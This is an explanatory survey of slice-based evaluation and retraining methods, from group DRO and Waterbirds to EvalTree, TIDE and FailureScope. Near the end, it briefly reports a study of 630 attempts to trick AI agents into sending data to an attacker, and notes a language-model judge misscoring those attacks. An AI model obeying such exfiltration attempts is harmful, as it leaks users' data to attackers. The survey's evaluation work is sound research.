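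As with MCGrad, some of the benefit may come from using a second model, since Gemma4-31B is larger than the model it assessed. But when Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, adding reasoning slices still reduced the error by about 5% to 9%. The method requires only a stable link between features of the written reasoning and mistakes, even if the reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

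That link can break when the questions change. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on each dataset and applied them to the other three. With both kinds of slices, the corrected scores had a lower error than the original ones in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was a correction fitted on PopQA, where the model got 21% of answers right, and applied to MMLU, where it got 83% right. The error rose from 0.233 to 0.269, probably because the correction had been fitted to mostly wrong answers. With topic slices alone, the error rose to 0.432.

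### Correcting language models used as judges

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges can favor the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (Stradiotti et al., 2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on a slice. For example, if a judge gives longer answers an average score of 0.75 but people prefer them 60% of the time, the scores on that slice are 0.15 too high on average.

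Their method, CaLLM, subtracts the embedding of one answer from that of the other, compresses the result, and gives it to MCGrad along with the judge's score. On five datasets with the judge Muse-Glimmer-30B, CaLLM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. No competing method in the main comparison exceeded 36% for position, 22% for length or 31% for model family. Some of those methods, such as asking the judge a second time with the answers swapped, don't learn from human choices. In a separate comparison with ordinary recalibration methods that do, CaLLM had a lower error in all 14 combinations of a dataset and a bias.

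The method has no direct information about position, length or family unless someone adds it. Adding this information reduced the error further in every case, as the results for position bias show. The errors are percentages.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Error without named slices | Error with named slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Arena | 53,800 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
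| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

The remaining error is much larger on the small datasets. Stradiotti and colleagues found no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations after applying CaLLM. But as with the face-recognition tests, this test is easier to pass on a small dataset. MT-Bench passed with an error of 13.4%, and the two combinations that failed were on the largest datasets.

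The judge's accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and its log loss fell by about 24%. Better calibration can raise accuracy when it moves a score across 0.5. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a score of 0.55, but people prefer that answer in only 40% of such cases. Correcting the score to 0.4 makes the judge choose the second answer, which raises its accuracy on those cases from 40% to 60%. The embeddings also give MCGrad information about the answers, so it can learn which answers people prefer as well as how the judge errs.

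The method is also limited by people's preferences, because most of its labels are human choices. If the people in a dataset prefer long answers regardless of quality, a perfectly calibrated judge will predict that preference and keep giving longer answers higher scores.

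## How is a model retrained to do better on failing slices?

Retraining can improve a model's ability to tell cases apart by changing which features it relies on, whereas recalibration only corrects its scores. Developers either change how training uses existing examples or collect more examples from the failing slices.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. A slice with 1% of the examples has little effect on that average, so a model can do well overall by using a shortcut that fails on the slice. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the performance gap between slices can widen as imbalance in the data strengthens a spurious correlation.

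### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest change is to give small slices more weight. Let *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) be the average loss on slice *g* for a model with parameters θ. Training then minimizes

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_g w_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

In ordinary training, the weight *w*<sub>g</sub> is the slice's share of the data. Reweighting usually gives every slice the same weight.

Reweighting slices can greatly increase how much some examples count in training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study spurious correlations. Its images show birds placed on land or water backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Giving the four combinations of bird and background equal weight makes each of those 56 images count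 about 21 times as much.

Resampling has a similar effect without changing the loss. Oversampling shows the model the rare images more often. Undersampling discards images from the larger slices. In Waterbirds, cutting every slice to the size of the smallest, 56 images, would leave 224 in total.

Large weights make the result depend on a few examples. Suppose a slice contains 10% of 10,000 examples, and a developer raises its share of the total weight to 50%. An average over the reweighted data is then about as noisy as one over 3,600 equally weighted examples. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) tests using cross-validation to choose a weight between the slice's share of the training data and its share of the target population.

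### Minimizing the loss on the worst slice

Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, because some slices are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever slice is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm from Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each slice and adjusts it throughout training. It multiplies the weight by *e*<sup>ηL</sup>, where *L* is the slice's current loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose two slices each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 0.5, their weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The model's next updates then give more weight to the slice with the higher loss, and the weights shift toward the other slice if its loss becomes higher.

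This difference mattered when Sagawa and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Reweighting lowered accuracy on the worst-performing slice (worst-group accuracy) from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Reweighting seemed to overemphasize a rare slice at the expense of the others.

Group DRO helps little if a large network memorizes its training data, because the training loss is then close to zero on every slice. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, fully trained networks classified hair color correctly for 41.1% of the worst slice, with or without group DRO. When a much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented memorization, accuracy on the worst slice was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

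Small slices are still easier to memorize than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding *C*/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each slice's loss, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the slice's number of training examples. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for a slice of 56 examples and 0.03 for a slice of 3,500, so training gives more weight to the smaller slice. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

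### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a slice label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first model's mistakes as a guide. They train the first model for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong, which form the error set *E*. They then train a new model with extra weight λ on those examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta)\Bigr)$$

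Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example *i*. If λ is 20, each example the first model got wrong counts as much as 20 other examples.

The method works if the first model learns the shortcut before it memorizes the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or about 49 of the 56. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the error set but 1.2% of the training data. Some examples from other slices in the error set were useful too. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

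The mix of slices in the error set mattered more than the individual images. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same slice reduced worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. This suggests the method works mainly as approximate reweighting.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have learned to recognize waterbirds, but its last layer may give the background too much weight. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and a partly hidden waterbird has a bird feature of 0.5 while the land behind it has a background feature of −1. With weights of 1 for the bird and 0.8 for the background, the score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the network misclassifies the bird. Cutting the background's weight to 0.1 raises the score to 0.5 − 0.1 =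 0.4, which corrects the error.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last layer on a small, balanced set of held-out examples:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\bigl(W\phi(x_i)+b,\ y_i\bigr)$$

The function φ gives the fixed features of an image *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the image's label, and *W* and *b* are the last layer's parameters. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the last layer has about 4,000 parameters when there are two classes, while the whole network has more than 20 million. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough to retrain the last layer.

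The retraining examples should be new to the network. If it has memorized an image, its features may already fit the label so well that the last layer has no error to correct. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) sets aside part of the training data for this step. The method performed well compared with group DRO and Just Train Twice, and it adds only one setting, the fraction of data to set aside.

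Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned the feature that matters. For example, if a network has no feature that distinguishes a collapsed lung from a healthy one when no chest drain is present, changing the weights on its other features won't create one.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

These results from 2019 and 2021 set the pattern for later work. All figures are percentages.

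| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst slice | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary training (Liu and colleagues) | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| Reweighting by resampling | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

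Simple reweighting achieved most of group DRO's improvement on both datasets. Just Train Twice, which doesn't need slice labels in the training set, came close to reweighting but had the lowest average accuracy on CelebA. Every method lowered average accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised the overall error rate from 3.0% to 6.5%.

The two results for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by 9 points on the worst slice, although both teams chose their settings by worst-group accuracy. A new method can therefore look better because its developers tuned the ordinary model less carefully.

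Last-layer retraining gives similar results on CelebA. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% for DFR and between 80.7% and 85.7% for three related methods.

### Choosing when to stop and which slices to check

When training stops can matter as much as the training method. On Waterbirds, stopping early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 86.0%, because the network had not yet memorized the small slices. With ordinary training, stopping early lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%, because the model had learned the common combinations of bird and background first.

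Developers usually choose the stopping point and other settings by testing on validation data. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst slice | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| Learning from Failure, a related method | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |

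The entries are worst-group accuracies in percent. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, both methods did worse on the worst slice than the ordinary models in the previous table. Methods that train without slice labels therefore still need them for validation. *ProME* (2026) also infers groups during training but uses labelled validation slices to select the final model.

The validation set can be fairly small. Just Train Twice kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images, but that accuracy fell to 76.0% with about half as many. With so few images, the developer might choose a stopping point because of a lucky result on one slice, so the developer needs a separate test set to measure the final result.

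A developer also has to know which slices to check. One who hasn't noticed that a model relies on backgrounds won't have validation slices for waterbirds on land. Slice discovery can suggest such slices, but any it misses won't be used to choose the model.

### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

Recent comparisons suggest that these methods help most when the model has learned a shortcut that fails on a slice, and much less when the slice is merely rare. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* tested rare slices in tabular data. It trained models on census data in which women were 10%, 20% or 30% of the sample, then tested them on equal numbers of women and men. It did the same with race in the COMPAS data on reoffending.

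With the smaller group at 30%, reweighting raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.1% on the census data and from 66.1% to 66.5% on COMPAS. Within each group, the researchers kept the relationship between inputs and outcomes the same in training and testing. If one set of rules works about equally well for both groups, giving one group more weight changes little.

Pan and colleagues studied spurious correlations in images and text and asked whether a balanced training set is always best. They started with a mathematical model in which a classifier combines two features, such as the bird and the background. Its accuracy on a slice is

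$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ measure how clearly the bird and background features separate their two categories, τ is the weight on the background relative to the bird, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign is plus when the background fits the bird and minus when it doesn't. This version of the formula applies when the classifier doesn't favor either kind of bird.

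A classifier trained on balanced data ignores the background, so τ is zero. When *m*₁ = *m*₂ = 2, this classifier is 92.1% accurate on every slice. Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy across slices for thousands of other mixes and found that a tenth of them reached at least 91.8%. They conclude that many unbalanced mixes are nearly as good as a balanced one.

Balance matters more for the worst slice than for the average. If τ is 0.1, the formula gives 93.9% when the background fits and 89.7% when it doesn't. The average is 91.8%, which is 0.3 points below the balanced result, but the worst slice is 2.4 points below it.

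Pan and colleagues also used their model to calculate which change in the mix of slices would raise average accuracy fastest. They tested this on 9,000 images from a version of Waterbirds. Oversampling to make the slices equal in size barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Oversampling to the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%, and undersampling to that mix raised it to 84.8%. Undersampling may have done better because repeated copies of an image are easy to memorize. They chose a starting mix for which the theory predicted a large benefit, so typical gains may be smaller.

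A retrained model can also do well on a slice but do worse when the mix of cases within that slice changes. For example, a model retrained on one kind of night-time photograph may still fail on another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of cases within the smallest slice of CelebA between training and testing. A method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original test, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% on the changed one.

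### A medical method said to close diagnostic gaps

*New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported that a new training method narrowed gaps between patient groups without reducing overall accuracy. The method, CMAC-MMD, comes from *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), later published in *npj Digital Medicine*. There is fairly good evidence that it improves overall performance on skin cancer, but only weak evidence that it narrows the gaps.

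CMAC-MMD works with models that match images to text. For each training image, it measures how much more closely the image matches its correct description than the closest incorrect one. It then adds a penalty when the distribution of this margin differs between slices, such as women under 40 and men over 60. The penalty is meant to make the model equally decisive for every slice. Equal decisiveness isn't the same as calibration, because some slices may be harder to diagnose and should have less confident scores.

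Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on photographs of skin lesions. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest shares of cancers found in any slice.

| Method | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Group DRO | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Oversampling | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Reweighting did almost as well as CMAC-MMD, so most of the reported gain didn't require a new method. Group DRO had a lower AUROC than ordinary training and barely reduced the gap.

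The paper also lists how many cancers the models missed in each slice, which gives these results:

| Slice | Cancers in test set | Found by ordinary training | Found by CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 11 (85%) |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 49 (89%) | 52 (95%) |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 55 (82%) | 58 (87%) |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 56 (85%) | 57 (86%) |
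| Men over 60 | 170 | 142 (84%) | 149 (88%) |

CMAC-MMD found more cancers in every slice, 333 in total compared with 315. But these counts imply that the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.20, not from 0.50 to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues trained each model three times and reported averages, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The gap also depends on very few patients. CMAC-MMD's improvement for women up to 40 is three more cancers found out of 13. Even if it found those three and missed none that the ordinary model had found, a split that lopsided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues report a much stronger result, a z-score of 16.1. Their test gives that value if it treats the two gaps as percentages of all 1,990 test images, but each gap depends only on the cancers in two slices.

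The results for glaucoma, an eye disease, are less convincing. The paper reports that the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but its counts by slice imply a small increase, from 0.30 to 0.32. The counts also include 226 younger non-white men in the test set, although the paper reports only 162 in the whole dataset. Overall, the model still missed 521 of 721 glaucoma cases, compared with 549 after ordinary training.

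Zhang and colleagues also tested the skin model on about 12,000 images from another source. The gap was 0.15 with CMAC-MMD and 0.23 with ordinary training, which supports their claim. AUROC was 0.76 with CMAC-MMD and 0.77 with ordinary training, so the improvement in overall performance did not carry over to these images.

### Deciding which data to collect

If a slice fails because it has too few examples, collecting more may help more than reweighting the existing ones. A learning curve shows how quickly error falls as examples are added. Error is often roughly *bn*<sup>−a</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples in the slice, *b* sets the overall level, and a larger *a* means that error falls faster.

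Suppose slice A follows 2*n*<sup>−0.3</sup> and slice B follows 0.35*n*<sup>−0.05</sup>. With 1,000 examples each, both have an error rate of about 25%, but they respond very differently to new data:

| Examples added | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| 1,000 to A | 20.5% | 24.8% | 22.6% |
| 500 to each | 22.3% | 24.3% | 23.3% |
| 1,000 to B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 24.6% |

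Doubling the data lowers the error by 4.7 points on A and 0.8 points on B. B would need about 46,000 examples to match A's new error rate of 20.5%. When a curve is as flat as B's, it is worth looking for another cause of the errors, such as wrong labels or a missing input, before paying for more data.

Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, turn this reasoning into a purchasing plan. Their program trains models on random subsets of the data, measures each slice's loss and fits a curve to the results. It then chooses how many examples *d*<sub>i</sub> to add to each slice, which currently has *n*<sub>i</sub>:

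$$\min_{d}\ \sum_i \hat L_i+\lambda\sum_i\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{\hat L_i}{A}-1\Bigr),\qquad \hat L_i=b_i(n_i+d_i)^{-a_i}$$

The total cost must equal the budget. The first sum is the predicted loss, and the second penalizes slices whose loss is above the current average, *A*. In the example, if λ is zero and all examples cost the same, all the new data would go to slice A until it had about 4,000 examples. A larger λ puts more of the budget into slices with above-average loss, even if their curves are flatter.

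New data for one slice can also change the results on others. When Tae and Whang added photographs of white men to the training data of a model that classified faces by race, the loss fell for white women but rose for most other slices. Their program therefore buys data in batches and refits the curves before the balance between slices changes too much.

They compared it with buying the same amount of data for every slice, using a budget of 3,000 images or 300 census records. The gap is the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss.

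| Dataset | Loss, equal amounts | Loss, Slice Tuner | Gap, equal amounts | Gap, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Faces | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census records | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Overall loss improved only slightly, but the gap between slices narrowed by a quarter on the clothing images. Because all the slices started with equal amounts of data, buying data until every slice was the same size gave the same results as buying equal amounts for each slice.

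The savings may be smaller in practice, because Tae and Whang used 500 labelled validation examples per slice to measure the curves. In one of their experiments, each slice had only 200 training examples. A developer with that little data might do better by training on some of the validation examples first. The program also can't handle overlapping slices, such as women and people over 80.

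## How is slicing used on language models?

People use language models for tasks as different as writing proofs and planning trips, so no fixed list of attributes covers all the slices that might matter. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, may record that a question is about geometry, but the model may have failed it because it made an arithmetic mistake or ignored an instruction. Developers therefore usually have a second language model read each question and name the skill it requires. They use these labels in place of recorded attributes, though the labels are more likely to be wrong than an attribute such as a patient's recorded age.

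One question can also require several skills. A wrong answer to a question that needs both trigonometry and algebra doesn't show which is weak. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini list every skill needed for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. It listed 2.9 skills per question on average, in 13,276 different wordings, which they merged into 100 skills. They then separated the skills by fitting a statistical model to the answers of 3,811 language models. If a language model gets nearly all the algebra-only questions right, its failures on questions that need both algebra and trigonometry mostly lower its estimated trigonometry ability. For a typical language model, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.73 with its accuracy on new questions that needed those skills.

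### How EvalTree builds a tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange a benchmark's questions in a tree, with broad skills near the top and narrow ones near the bottom. Their program works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes one phrase describing the skill required, without mentioning the question's details.
2. Another model computes an embedding of each phrase.
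3. A clustering program divides the questions into 2 to 10 groups with similar phrases, then divides each group in the same way.
4. Working upward from the individual questions, GPT-4o mini sums up the phrases in each group as a single skill.

In the third step, the program tries every number of groups and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. If a question's average distance is *a* to the rest of its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.6. The program stops dividing a group when no division has a positive average score.

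Each group is a node of the tree and can serve as a slice. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions that involved calculating combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The tree depends only on the questions and solutions, so developers can reuse it for any model. But because each question gets only one phrase, a question that needs both trigonometry and algebra appears in only one branch.

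### Choosing how specific a weakness to report

The user sets an accuracy threshold, τ. At each node, EvalTree runs a binomial test, which gives the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would get as few questions right as the tested model did, or fewer. If the probability is below 5%, EvalTree marks the node as weak. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a model gets 40 of 100 algebra questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would get 40 or fewer right 2.8% of the time, so EvalTree marks algebra as weak.

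EvalTree then checks the node's children, the narrower skills directly below it, and reports the node only if every child with at least 20 questions is also weak. Suppose the model got 24 of 40 questions right on basic operations and 16 of 60 on abstract algebra. Basic operations is not weak, so "algebra" would be too broad a description. EvalTree moves down and reports abstract algebra if its own large children are all weak too. If both branches of algebra had been weak, EvalTree would have reported algebra as a single weakness. It doesn't search below a node it has reported, so the reported slices never overlap.

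Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for multiple tests, and they leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold, τ. A low threshold makes false alarms less likely. For example, if a model's true accuracy on a slice of 50 questions is 48.7%, the test with τ = 0.4 would call the slice weak only about once in 1,000 times. But no threshold gives a known rate of false alarms for the whole tree, because that rate depends on how many slices have a true accuracy close to the threshold. Zeng and colleagues also sorted new questions into finished trees, which is a better check against false alarms. Accuracy on the questions that landed in weak slices was generally below the threshold.

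They also simulated test results for a model with ten known weaknesses. In one version, the model had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, and each weakness that a question tested divided that chance by five, so one weakness reduced it to 14%. On average, 71% of the questions that required a skill EvalTree reported as weak tested a real weakness, compared with 48% for TextDiff and 35% for QualEval, two earlier methods. However, EvalTree covered only 81% of the questions affected by a weakness, while TextDiff covered 95% and QualEval, whose descriptions were much broader, covered nearly 100%.

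### Do the weak slices hold up on newer models?

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared EvalTree with its own method, also called TIDE, on five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of four benchmarks, the study used 1,500 questions to find weak slices and another 1,500 to check them. The slices EvalTree flagged had below-average accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. But their order often changed on the new questions, with a median rank correlation of only 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer who fixed only the slice EvalTree ranked worst could easily have picked the wrong one.

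TIDE uses the models' results to build the tree. GPT-5.2 reads the questions and reference answers, proposes ten rules for dividing the questions, such as by topic or number of steps, and sorts the questions under each rule. The program then compares the rules by their gain:

$$G=\alpha\Bigl[\bar V(B)-\sum_k w_k\bar V(B_k)\Bigr]+(1-\alpha)\Bigl[\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Sep}(B_k)-\mathrm{Sep}(B)\Bigr]$$

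Here *B* is the set of questions, *B*<sub>k</sub> is one of the groups and *w*<sub>k</sub> is that group's share of the questions. *V̄* measures how much a model's scores vary from question to question, averaged over the models, and Sep measures how much the models' average scores differ. The weight α is 0.5 by default. The first part rewards groups on which each model is consistently right or consistently wrong, and the second rewards groups on which the models differ.

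Suppose a single model gets half of 200 questions right, which gives a variance of 0.25. Dividing the questions by topic produces two groups with 50% accuracy each, so the first part is zero. Dividing them by the size of the numbers they contain produces groups with 80% and 20% accuracy. The variance within each group is 0.16, so the first part is 0.09 and TIDE ranks this rule higher.

TIDE's median rank correlation was 0.90, probably because its slices are large and balanced, and its use of the models' results probably contributed little. By default, TIDE divides questions only into groups of at least 100, while EvalTree can report slices with fewer than ten. TIDE also penalizes lopsided divisions. When Chen and colleagues chose among the proposed rules at random, the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. Without the penalty for lopsided divisions, it fell to 0.55. Using the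 results did help TIDE find weaknesses. Accuracy on the weak slices was 13.6 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy with the full method, but only 1.5 points below with random rules.

The slices show differences between models that look almost equal overall. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2%. On anatomy, GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Claude 81.0%, while on contract law GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8%. These gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference if the slices are small. The anatomy scores could come from 65 and 85 correct answers out of 105, a gap that chance would rarely produce, or from 13 and 17 out of 21, where chance could more easily explain the four-question difference.

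### Training on the reported weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree's list of weaknesses could guide the collection of training data. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for MATH and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. With τ set to 0.4, EvalTree found nine weaknesses on MATH and five on DS-1000. GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 new problems with answers, each aimed at a randomly chosen weakness. For comparison, it also wrote 128 from a general description of the benchmark's skills and 128 for each of the two earlier methods. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

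| Accuracy | Llama on MATH | DeepSeek-Coder on DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| After training guided by EvalTree | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| The same, with a different clustering method | 52.9% | 33.4% |

On MATH, the gain of 3.7 points was 2.5 times the gain from the general description, which was therefore about 1.5 points. EvalTree's guidance also did better than both earlier methods, and slightly better than training on questions directly from the benchmark. Every strategy used the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference. The standard errors across seeds were only about 0.3 points. But the gain on DS-1000 depends heavily on how the program builds the tree, as the last row shows.

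The experiment doesn't show why the guidance worked, because GPT-4o mini saw both a description of the weakness and five sample questions from that slice. The samples alone may have produced some of the gain. The results are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the models improved most on their weak slices. The experiment also didn't test whether training on math made Llama worse at writing or coding. In both cases, a stronger model supplied the answers, but developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use.

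*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to law and finance, using four open models with up to 8 billion parameters and about 1,000 synthetic examples for each. The trained models were tested on 13 benchmarks that had not been used to find the weaknesses. Training on data guided by EvalTree gave better results than training on data based on random questions from the same field in five of the eight combinations of model and field, and the average gain across all eight was 0.7 points. This is much weaker support than the original experiment gave.

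Their own method, CRAFT, slices the grading criteria instead of the questions. An answer to one legal question might have to cite the right statute, apply an exception and reach a conclusion, and a model can fail one of these while passing the others. CRAFT's data beat the random data in all eight combinations, by an average of 3.1 points. This suggests that separating the skills within a question helps, although CRAFT also builds its tree and chooses its weak slices differently from EvalTree. Each score comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so a second training run could change some of the smaller differences.

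### A weakness that came from the voters

A weak slice sometimes reveals a problem with the test. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They ranked 64 models by wins and losses at each node. At a node about ethical and inclusive communication in sensitive contexts, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

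An automatic moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% on the whole site. The stronger models often refused such requests, and voters preferred models that complied. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters chose the toxic answer 86.8% of the time at this node, compared with 50.9% on the whole site. They chose the non-toxic answer 2.6% of the time at this node and 28.0% on the whole site, and the rest were ties.

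The node's percentages could come from as few as 38 comparisons, 33 of them won by the toxic answer. Even with so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 94%, well above the rate for the whole site. As with the health-care model that predicted cost, the label measured something other than what its users wanted. A developer who treated the low ranking as a failure and trained the model to win those votes would have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

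### Grouping questions by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions into slices mainly by which models fail them, since the same models can fail questions on different subjects. Saban collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. The method represents each question as a list of 18 passes and failures, combined with a text embedding that has much less weight. Clustering produced 25 slices, most of which mixed questions from several benchmarks. GPT-5.4 named each slice after reading five examples.

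The slices are meant to reduce the testing needed to diagnose a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, built the slices from the other 17, and used a small sample of questions to estimate which slices were hardest for the left-out model. The table compares ways of choosing the sample by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of slices ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

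| Questions | Random | Balanced across benchmarks | Most uncertain questions | Balanced across FailureScope's slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With 50 questions, FailureScope put about 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for randomly chosen questions. With 100 questions, balancing the sample across benchmarks worked just as well.

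A more serious doubt is whether the models really failed these questions. The records show all four leading models failing the same 356 of 500 questions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. That would put GPT-5.4's accuracy at no more than 29%, but Chen and colleagues measured it at 88.7%. The records also show all four models failing the same 453 of 500 basic Python problems. These two benchmarks account for 809 of the 836 recorded failures shared by all four models.

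Faulty scoring is a more likely explanation than real weakness. In a slice about business governance, for example, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. Saban scored GPT-5.4's answers but took Llama's results from a public leaderboard, so the slice may mostly reflect a difference between the two scoring methods. If so, the values in the table measure how well a sample predicts recorded failures, many of which may not be real.

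Saban did find a scoring failure in another part of the study, which examined 630 attempts to trick AI agents into sending data to an attacker. For one type of attack, a language model acting as judge labeled 73% to 100% of attempts successful, depending on the agent, although no agent had run a network command. For another type, the judge labeled none of the attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 successful, although that agent had run network commands in 30% of them.

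### How far slices depend on the labelling model

In FailureScope, the models' results largely determine which questions belong together, so a different labelling model would mainly change the slices' names. Saban had GPT-5.4-nano relabel an earlier set of 15 slices. Its labels matched GPT-5.4's on the type of failure, such as missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, for 11 of them. After allowing for chance, agreement was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-nano also rated only 54.7% of 150 sampled questions as fitting their slice's name. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic slices and 30.0% for parts of the largest and most varied slice. GPT-5.4-nano is the smaller model, so some of the disagreement may come from its mistakes.

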